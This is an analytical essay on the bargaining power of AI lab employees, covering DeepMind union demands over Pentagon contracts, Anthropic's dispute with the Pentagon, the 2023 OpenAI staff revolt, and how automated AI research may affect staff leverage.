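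The writers won less on scripts than Andrias's summary suggests. Their agreement bars studios from treating AI output as a writer's work, which protects writers' pay and credits. Studios also may not force writers to use AI, and they must disclose when material they give writers came from AI. But the agreement did not settle whether studios could train AI on the scripts they owned. The union only reserved the right to argue that they couldn't.

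The Hollywood unions also had an advantage that lab staff lack. They negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for all the major studios together. This arrangement is about as close as American private industry comes to sectoral bargaining. Accepting the AI rules didn't put any big studio at a disadvantage to its main competitors, because they were signing the same rules. Google would not have that protection if it gave up a contract that OpenAI was free to keep.

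Other unions have since won comparable terms one employer at a time. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* reports that the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. The contract at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, requires that AI support workers and not replace them. It also requires management to notify the union and negotiate before introducing new AI tools.

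The best example for Andrias's argument is Politico, where management, without the union's permission, introduced AI reporting tools that made mistakes. The union took the company to arbitration, and management dismantled the tools. The journalists, who could see the problem up close, protected their own work and also spared readers some bad reporting, which is the kind of public benefit Andrias has in mind.

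### From members' own work to the employer's customers

These agreements all govern how an employer uses AI on or around its own workers. The demands over Israel and the Pentagon concern whom Google sells to, and none of the contracts Axios describes restricts an employer's choice of customers. Microsoft, for example, accepted limits on AI inside ZeniMax but also signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon.

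According to Rutgers University, research by May and Paris found that AI's "ambiguous status as a subject of bargaining" holds back union efforts to control it. If it is unclear whether an American employer has to negotiate over AI in the workplace, a union will find it even harder to insist on negotiating over the use of AI in war.

Andrias also cites the autoworkers, who turned low-wage jobs into middle-class ones and whose leaders later supported the civil rights movement. Their support was mostly money and political campaigning, which a union can provide without its employer's agreement. When the United Auto Workers tried to bargain for the public, it failed. In the winter of 1945 it struck General Motors for a 30% raise with no increase in car prices, so that customers would not pay for it. General Motors refused to negotiate over prices, and after 113 days the workers settled for a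 smaller raise and no promise on prices.

Another of the DeepMind demands, the right to refuse work on moral grounds, has a closer precedent. Many newspaper contracts let reporters take their names off a story they object to, though the paper can still print it. The demand to negotiate over AI that affects staff's own jobs has even closer precedents, including the ZeniMax clause, which covers much of that demand.

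## The case against relying on lab staff

Lovely and Andrias disagree about how long lab staff will keep their power, but both assume staff have some now. Several people who have worked at Google think most of that power has already gone. Other critics object to staff using it at all, or think it cannot address the most important dangers.

### Whether the peak has already passed

The day before the DeepMind unions sent their letter, Fortune published *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Its fullest account comes from Laura Nolan (not the reporter), who resigned from Google over Project Maven. Besides the layoffs and cost-cutting, she points out that companies want to move money into AI, which they think may even replace engineers. She also says Google learned from Maven and closed its internal social network and many of its internal mailing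 lists, making it harder for employees to organise.

The number of signatures fits her account. Thousands of employees signed the petition against Maven, while the letter against the classified deal had about 1,000 names by early May. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that some colleagues had never heard of the letter, and that many did not know about the deal because Google had not clearly told them it was negotiating one. This researcher wanted to use "the little leverage that exists" to get more transparency, a much smaller demand than cancelling a contract. A second researcher said leverage was never "very direct", which is more damaging to Lovely's argument because it suggests that staff did not have much leverage even at its peak.

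*Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how one internal campaign failed. Its author defied the company, trying first to stop Google selling cloud services to agencies of the Department of Homeland Security and then to prevent the military deal.

The organisers reply that a union could restore what staff have lost. They have a good case on internal communication, since Google can close its own mailing lists but not a union's. Laura Nolan's other points are mostly about technology workers in general. The spending on AI that squeezes ordinary engineers also pays for the bidding war over leading researchers, so it may weaken the engineers' bargaining power while strengthening the researchers'.

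Lovely already accepts that letters have stopped working, and his argument is about withholding labour. A thousand signatures caused Google some embarrassment but didn't interrupt its work, so their failure is weak evidence about what a strike would do. Much better evidence would be an open stoppage by Gemini's researchers, or a count of the researchers who left over the April deal with an estimate of what it cost Google to replace them.

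### How Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon

Many people think staff should not force Google to drop a military contract, even if they could. This became a public dispute in February 2026, when the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic give up its limits on military use. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic.

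American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon forbade using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involved. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

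In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening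 to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

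Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

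Anthropic's case matters for the bargaining power of Google's staff because the government has shown how much the company could lose by giving in to them. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the appeals ruling lets the government punish American companies for refusing Pentagon demands. If Google's executives agree, their staff will have to threaten the company with more harm than a blacklisting would cause.

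### Who should decide on military use

Michael made the constitutional argument in February that Congress writes the laws, agencies turn them into regulations, and companies comply. He said that for one company to add its own policies on top "is not democratic" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026).

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, argues that contractual limits on autonomous weapons give a company some say over military policy. He thinks those decisions belong to people whom voters can remove. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes him at length. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, for example, somebody has to decide what counts as autonomous, and whether it is defensive to park a carrier group off the coast of a country that considers the United States an aggressor.

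Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, agrees with Luckey, but his argument is about power. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that important, Thompson argues, no government will let a private company keep the final say over how AI is used. He shares the worry about surveillance but wants new laws to deal with it, because he thinks relying on an unelected executive leads to something more despotic.

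Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, argues in The Washington Times (2026) that Ford built bombers for the government during the Second World War without asking to review the target lists, and that nobody expects a baker who supplies a mess hall to approve the rules of engagement.

Some heads of AI companies tell their own staff much the same. At a meeting days after OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal, Sam Altman told employees that they might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* (2026).

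Google's public defence is milder. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, answered the April letter with a memo in which he wrote that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies" (quoted in The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, 2026). A spokesperson, quoted in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026), called the arrangement responsible and repeated Google's view that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

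Google therefore holds roughly the same opinion as Anthropic did, but it did not insist on it and left the decision about surveillance to the government. Under the contract, according to Nolan, the Pentagon "should not" use Gemini in those ways, but legal experts think this wording creates no enforceable obligation. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI reads the contract as obliging Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful use. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful".

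Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who has long called for government oversight of AI, gives the best reply to Luckey. Wiblin (2026) accepts that a military might reasonably prefer a supplier with fewer conditions, and would hardly have objected if the Pentagon had just ended the contract. But he argues that a company which declines to supply something is not governing anybody. In his view, undemocratic states such as China and North Korea are the ones that don't let anyone refuse their offers. He adds that the Pentagon accepted the same contract termination terms from OpenAI that it had called intolerable from Anthropic.

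Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) notes that sellers of technology often restrict who can use it or where, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can look elsewhere. Leamer's example is unusual because the baker sets no such terms.

Michael's appeal to Congress is also weaker than it sounds. Hegseth, not Congress, set the rule that AI suppliers must accept any lawful use, in a memorandum issued on 9 January. The technology blogger John Gruber (2026), who read Thompson's column as a case against rule by corporations, still observed that Congress was absent from the affair. In Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), Altman puts elected governments above private companies but promises that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal.

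These replies are weaker against Luckey's point about definitions. Michael told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, "veto" is a fair word for it. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

The critics object much less to a company that stays out altogether. Joel Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may "decline its business", but objects when it becomes embedded in military systems and then reserves "a private veto over lawful operations". By that standard, the April letter, which asked Google to turn down all classified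 work, is easier to defend than Anthropic's two limits, although it asked for far more. The independent ethics body that DeepMind's staff want would be harder to defend if it could overrule the Pentagon after Google had signed.

The organisers claim a duty to intervene. According to Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* (2026), the April letter says that proximity to the technology "creates a responsibility" to prevent its worst uses. This argument is reasonably strong for autonomous weapons, because engineers know how their models fail, but weaker for surveillance. Engineers can explain what AI makes possible, but they have no special authority on whether a state should be allowed to profile its citizens, which is an ordinary political question.

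Andrias's simpler answer is that executives and investors now make these decisions alone. Giving staff a say would take power from Google's management, and Congress could still legislate. It is also somewhat unclear which voters Michael has in mind. DeepMind's bargaining unit is in London, where most staff presumably cannot vote for Congress, and his argument does not address their demand about Israel. An American might fairly answer that people in London have even less right to set limits for the American military.

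Courts can decide what the government may do to a company that refuses, but not whether the company should refuse. A law would change the argument more, because staff are now mostly trying to supply rules that Congress hasn't set. If Congress set rules for AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, staff who demanded stricter ones would be trying to override an elected legislature.

### Whether lab staff can speak for the public

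Leamer also asks why a software engineer in a San Francisco office should have more say over a mission than generals or members of Congress. Hegseth was ruder, writing of "the ideological whims of Big Tech". The underlying worry is reasonable, because lab staff are few and highly paid, and they chose to work on a technology that many other people fear.

Lab staff also have mixed motives. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says in an article on the news site CuencaHighLife that people feel there will be few opportunities to make money in the future. The article describes tech workers scrambling for lucrative AI jobs despite ethical qualms. The writer Jasmine Sun, interviewed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has written that most people she knows in AI think the median person is "screwed". Her interviewer remarks that these people have no real solution and keep building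 anyway. It would be odd to rely on them to protect the median person, especially if they have a financial stake in the outcome.

Lab staff may also have different priorities from the public. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes an average manager who uses AI mostly for searching and writing emails, and worries that it might threaten their job. DeepMind's staff have put military contracts first, whereas a public that mainly fears unemployment might have chosen another priority.

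Andrias could reply that giving staff a voice only has to improve on the present arrangement. Executives are fewer and richer than their employees, and the public did not elect them either. On military use, staff may even be closer to public opinion. Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which almost twice as many Americans wanted AI companies to limit what the military does with their products as wanted the military to use them freely. But the poll was about limits, whereas the DeepMind staff want to end American military use of Google's AI completely. Many people who support limits might well oppose a complete ban.

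Resignations could make staff less representative over time. OpenAI lost at least one senior employee over its Pentagon deal, and *Why I left Google DeepMind* explains another departure. If the people with the strongest objections keep leaving, those who remain will be the most comfortable with the work. A union might slow this by giving objectors a reason to stay.

Pollsters could ask lab staff and the public the same questions, especially about automation and taxes, where their interests are most likely to conflict. How staff act when a public demand costs them money would be even better evidence. DeepMind's founders failed that test in 2017, when they took higher pay and stayed. A union that turned down a pay rise rather than drop an ethics demand would partly answer the objection.

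### Choosing customers while still building the technology

Some critics on the left think the dispute over military customers is too narrow. The AI Now Institute, a research group, argues in *Artificial Power* that the harm comes from the industry's entire vision for AI, which it says devalues people's crafts and undermines their security whether or not the technology works well. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI would gradually corrode liberal democracy by concentrating capital, even if it worked exactly as intended and nobody used it maliciously. On that view, Google would still do most of the damage if it refused all military customers.

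Writers who worry about AI safety reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. If the main danger is a system that nobody can control, it matters less who buys the current one. Lovely himself concedes most of this objection, since he does not expect staff to turn their employers away from automating human labour.

A dispute over customers can be narrow. Anthropic refused two uses of Claude but went on training more capable models. In the statement that Stratechery reproduces, Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. A reader who commented on Wiblin's post said they had seen many people in the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI risk, become uncritical supporters of Anthropic because it was standing up to a worse actor. Staff who win a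 fight over a contract could likewise make people less critical of their employer.

Lovely answers that staff are one part of a much larger movement, and the rest of it has to come from outside the labs. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is the best evidence that staff can help start such a movement. Axios reports that Coxon's warning led many members of Congress to call for new AI regulation. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months in a junior post, so the company could presumably have filled the job easily. The warning carried weight because it came from an insider. Coxon's example therefore fits Lovely's claim that staff are irreplaceable less well than Andrias's claim that they can see risks early.

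Coxon may not have told the public anything new. Amodei had given similar warnings for years, and Axios attributes the reaction to tone and timing. Calls for regulation are also far from becoming law. If Congress does pass a law that limits how the labs develop AI, staff will have affected the larger risk without any leverage over their employers. Lovely's kind of power would affect that risk only if researchers refused to work on automated AI research and a lab slowed down as a result.

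## How hard lab staff are to replace today

A refusal to work slows a lab down only if the lab cannot easily get the work done some other way. Economists who study bargaining start from each side's fallback, which is what it would have if the talks failed. A worker with another good job waiting can hold out for better terms, and so can an employer with many applicants.

The mathematician John Nash gave this idea a simple form in 1950. Suppose workers and their employer can share a gain of S if they agree, but without an agreement the workers would have w and the employer e. If they are equally good at negotiating, each gets its fallback plus half of what remains, so the workers end up with (S + w − e) ÷ 2. The workers can improve their share by raising w, perhaps with a job offer from a rival, or by lowering e, which is the purpose of a strike. Raising w by a dollar or lowering e by a dollar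 gives them 50 cents more.

The formula suits pay disputes better than the dispute at DeepMind. An engineer who wants more money can get it by taking a rival's offer, but moving to OpenAI would not stop the Pentagon from using Gemini, and OpenAI has a classified contract of its own. For demands like these, staff have to get most of their leverage by making Google's fallback worse.

### A worked example with invented numbers

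Suppose a military contract earns Google $150 million a year in profit, and staff threaten a stoppage that would delay the next Gemini model by six weeks. If each week of delay would cost $100 million in profit, the stoppage would cost $600 million. Suppose also that dropping the contract would end the threat, and that Google considers only its profit over the next year. Conceding then has a lower expected cost than refusing if the probability of a stoppage is above 150 ÷ 600, or 25%.

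The answer changes a lot with the assumptions. All the figures in this table are invented too.

| Case | Cost of conceding | Cost of a stoppage | Conceding is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $150m | $600m | 25% |
| Other offices cover half the work | $150m | $300m | 50% |
| Google counts three years of the contract | $450m | $600m | 75% |
| Conceding also loses $1bn of other business | $1,150m | $600m | No probability |

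The last case is the most worrying for the organisers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million, a tiny sum next to its parent's 2024 revenue of $350 billion. A fairly modest threat might be enough if Google stood to lose only that contract, but its executives have seen the government blacklist Anthropic and may think they could lose much more.

Google could also refuse and wait to see whether anyone stopped work. If it gave in after one week, it would lose $100 million from the delay and $150 million from the contract. Conceding at the start therefore makes sense only if a stoppage is more than 60% likely. Staff would have to convince managers in advance that they would stop work, which is difficult for people who have never been on strike.

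### Substitutes, customers, chips and pay

Economists have a standard list of the conditions that make workers hard to do without, the Hicks–Marshall laws. *Labor Demand Elasticities*, a chapter from a labour economics textbook, states them in terms of elasticity, which is the percentage change in employment when pay rises by 1%. If employers cut few jobs in response to a pay rise, elasticity is low and the workers are in a strong position. That tends to happen when:

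- the employer has no good substitute for them;
- customers keep buying the product if its price goes up;
- other inputs would become more expensive if the employer tried to buy more of them;
- their pay is a small share of total costs.

According to the chapter, the fourth law can reverse if employers can replace workers more easily than customers can switch products. *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand* (Chirinko and Mallick, 2006) corrected a slip in Hicks's mathematics and showed that another of the laws does not always hold either, so it is safer to treat all four as tendencies. The laws are about pay, but an ethical demand can have a similar effect, because it makes a group of workers more costly to employ and gives the company a reason to employ fewer of them.

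For DeepMind's London staff, the nearest substitutes are Google's own researchers in California. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that power was shifting to the headquarters in Mountain View. In August Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in California, took over daily operations. Google denies that power is shifting and says it remains committed to London. If the engineers are right, a union confined to London could give Google one more reason to put new projects elsewhere. Google could hardly move London's work on Gemini in six weeks, but it might in two years. According to the textbook, employers respond more strongly to higher labour costs in the long run, when they can train people and reorganise production.

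Customers can switch fairly easily between Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. In the standard theory this weakens staff's bargaining power, because a lab that raises its prices to cover higher costs will lose business and need fewer people. During a stoppage, easy switching probably helps staff, because a lab with a late model loses business to its rivals. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought Google could do very well without the best model, since it also has its own chips, cloud business and applications. A stoppage should therefore worry Anthropic's managers more than Google's.

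A lab short of researchers might try to compensate with more computing power, but this is currently expensive. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips this year, according to 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity in the third quarter, which helped turn a second-quarter profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million. Labs also commit to computing capacity years ahead. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic had $630 billion of computing agreements and could not cancel 70% of them by value. If its researchers stopped work, it would still pay for the chips they had been using, although it could switch some to serving customers.

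Pay is a small share of a lab's costs, even at current rates. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter, or about $107,000 per person per month, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). Its revenue was $17 billion and its operating costs must have been about $17.6 billion, so staff accounted for roughly a tenth of costs. A 10% pay rise for everyone would have raised total costs by only about 1%. This helps to explain why labs pay so generously. It helps the DeepMind organisers less, because the cost to Google of losing the Pentagon as a customer does not depend on its wage bill.

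The four conditions suggest that, on the whole, lab staff have strong bargaining power over pay, but less when staff at one office of a very large company make demands about the company's customers.

### A few stars and a thousand colleagues

Lovely cited the billion-dollar pay packages that lab staff can command as evidence that they are irreplaceable. The best-known example is Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, whom Meta tried to hire in 2025. Meta's offer could have been worth up to $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and a strong share price, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Tulloch turned it down, joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed sum, and left in September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, adds that he delayed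 leaving until the company had launched its new Muse models. If he had been trying to use his leverage, he would have left before the launch.

Accounts also conflict over the $100 million signing bonuses that Meta reportedly offered that summer. Sam Altman and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, both confirmed the offers, but Meta's spokesperson denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size. 宁 argues that sums like these reflect what a company would lose if a rival hired the person. On this view, companies pay the premium to people who work on whichever step in building AI is hardest at the time, and it can disappear when another step becomes the hardest.

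Companies hiring AI researchers mostly want knowledge that nobody has written down. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that Chinese researchers call this knowledge the recipe. It includes the mix of data, the size of the model, the training route and many small tricks, and people learn it from experiments that can each cost tens of millions of yuan. A headhunter estimated that only 200 people in China could lead a large training run. Each company has a handful of researchers who earn 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year, and another 10 to 20 who earn more than 10 million. The largest group, whose industry nickname translates roughly as "hired hands", earns two to three million.

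The proposed bargaining unit at DeepMind probably has a similar makeup. Senior researchers there typically earn between $500,000 and $2 million, according to 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*. Pay at that level implies that they are scarce but not irreplaceable. Nolan reports that Google and the unions have already clashed over who should be in the unit. Without Gemini's main researchers, the unit would have much less leverage over the company.

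Meta has treated its most expensive recruits very differently from its other AI staff. In October 2025, months after making its enormous offers, the company cut about 600 jobs from its AI division but spared the new lab that housed those recruits. According to a count cited by 宁, Meta hired 778 research scientists over one year and lost 785.

Anthropic's growth also suggests that not every employee is irreplaceable. It had 300 employees around the end of 2023 (Pasricha, *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*) and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*, 2026). 宁 gives the median tenure of its researchers as 0.8 years. Hiring alone could explain such a short tenure, because the number of researchers grew by about 150% in a year, which would make about 60% of them new even if nobody had left. A leading lab can therefore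 do well with researchers who have mostly just arrived.

The thousand could still have leverage, because a group can be much harder to replace than any one of its members. When one engineer leaves, colleagues who know the same system can cover the work and train a successor. If they all stop together, nobody is left to do either. A union's case rests on this difference, and would hold even if Google could replace any one member within a month.

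### This year's departures from DeepMind

DeepMind's loss of several stars in 2026 gives some evidence of what happens when they leave. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced on 5 August that he was leaving, minutes after the news about Hassabis. An engineer told Nolan that Google had tried to keep some staff with large retention and equity bonuses.

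By then Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates. The engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed this on a failure to prioritise coding rather than on the departures, and one of them traced that failure to the summer of 2025. Google has since released Gemini 4, one of the strongest models available to the public, so losing some of the most famous researchers in the field evidently did not stop it from catching up. OpenAI has had a similar experience. According to 钟, nine of its 11 founding members have left.

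The delay also gives some idea of how much disruption Google can bear. Google missed its June target for a finished model by at least six weeks, about as long as the stoppage in the invented example. The delay hurt morale and may have hastened the change of leadership, but Google's other businesses carried on.

Alex Turner, who resigned from DeepMind over the Pentagon deal, recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind* thinking that Sundar Pichai might listen if "a few hard-to-replace people were ready to walk", and then that Dean alone might be enough. When Turner approached Dean in February about Google's work for immigration enforcement, Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud. Six months later Dean left to found a startup with three other senior researchers. Threatening to leave might have changed Google's mind about its contracts, but he does not seem to have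 tried it.

Many DeepMind staff in Britain also have non-compete clauses, which stop them from working for a rival for a set period after they leave. California, where some of their colleagues work, does not enforce such clauses. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind commonly used six-month clauses, including for engineers on Gemini, and that some senior researchers had year-long ones. DeepMind kept paying people during that period. Google said it used the clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

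A company that pays departing researchers not to work for a year must think they could harm it by joining a competitor. But the clauses also weaken researchers' threat to leave, because their knowledge of the lab's methods goes out of date during the wait. The clauses don't weaken the threat to strike, since strikers remain employees, and this gives London staff a reason to prefer striking to resigning.

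### What the organisers say about scarcity

Steinhorn's three interviewees were confident that the London staff have leverage, citing the scarcity of researchers and DeepMind's years without layoffs. Other technology companies were cutting jobs in the same period, including the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which laid off 14% of its staff in spring 2026.

All three have backed the union, and Steinhorn's newsletter, Hard Reset, belongs to The Worker Agency, a communications firm aligned with the labour movement. The claim about layoffs is plausible, because a company competing for researchers has little reason to lay them off. Union supporters are less likely to know how much DeepMind's managers worry about losing researchers.

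Steinhorn also suggests that the technology changes too fast for DeepMind to train replacements. I expect fast change to also make staff easier to replace, at least partly. If knowledge goes out of date within months, experienced researchers lose their advantage over new ones just as quickly, and Anthropic's short median tenure suggests that newcomers become useful quickly.

Sofia Liguori, the former researcher among the three, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance. She added that a strike was not close. A stoppage in maintenance would hurt Google much sooner than a late model would, because paying customers would notice. The research strikes the organisers have discussed would lack this advantage, since staff would continue to make minor updates.

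Liguori did gain some leverage by leaving, because she published her employment contract, which included a non-disparagement clause forbidding criticism of DeepMind for life. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend these clauses retroactively. Her leverage came from the publicity and did not depend on how hard she was to replace.

### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

Nearly all the staff of a frontier lab have threatened to leave only once, at OpenAI in November 2023, and they won within days. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors had no vote on it. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

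Negotiations over Altman's return failed that weekend. The board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group.

On Monday employees published a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. By the end of the day more than 700 of about 770 had signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Most of the signatories can't have been irreplaceable as individuals. OpenAI had only 375 employees in February of that year, by Pasricha's figures, so at least half the staff had been there less than ten months.

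Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. The letter said Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee, and Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised to match their pay. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so staff could have resumed much of their work under the same boss. California would not have enforced a non-compete against them. In Nash's terms, the staff's fallback was almost as good as their current jobs, while the board's was a company with hardly any staff. An employee later told Business Insider that nobody had really wanted to go to Microsoft, but the board could not safely rely on that.

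Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Brockman came back too, and Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, so the staff did not get everything they had asked for. They also gained no board seat and no guaranteed say in later decisions. Their victory weakened the board, which was supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its profits, and that should trouble anyone who expects staff leverage to serve the public.

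The OpenAI revolt is good evidence that lab staff can be impossible to replace when they act together, but much weaker evidence that they could make Google drop a contract. OpenAI's employees were supporting their chief executive and had the largest investor on their side, while DeepMind's organisers are opposing their executives without the support of such an investor. Google would also lose at least one customer by dropping a contract, whereas OpenAI lost none by reinstating Altman.

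OpenAI employees also had a financial reason to revolt. They had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk. Staff who campaign against a profitable contract have no such incentive.

The DeepMind staff would also need new jobs. Most of the obvious employers have signed classified agreements of their own. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and is hiring quickly, but taking all 1,200 would increase its workforce by more than a fifth, and it would presumably prefer to choose the best. The non-competes would keep many of the people it hired from starting for months.

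Early in 2026, during an ethical dispute over the Pentagon, just over 100 OpenAI employees signed the joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous killing. The company was much larger by then than it had been in 2023, and the letter did not commit anyone to leaving.

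## How automated AI research would change staff power

Lab staff are hard to replace as long as labs need people to do research. Lovely expects them to lose their leverage once AI can do all of it. AI already does much of the work, but that doesn't necessarily weaken staff yet, because losing a researcher who directs a lot of AI labour may set a lab back more than losing one who works alone.

### How much of the labs' work AI does now

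Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies. At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Coding is also only part of research. One reader suggested in a comment on Kwa's note that easier coding lets people test more product ideas while finding good ones about as often as before.

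METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can finish, measured by the time a human expert needs for them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. This horizon had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would be eight times as long after a year.

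In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The models did worse where success was harder to check. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Newsroom America gives the plausible reason that labs improve their models by rewarding successful attempts. This is easy when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but much harder when nobody will know for months whether a research direction was a good one. Choosing what to work on is therefore probably the part of the job that lab staff will keep longest.

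The most direct evidence about a whole lab comes from Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

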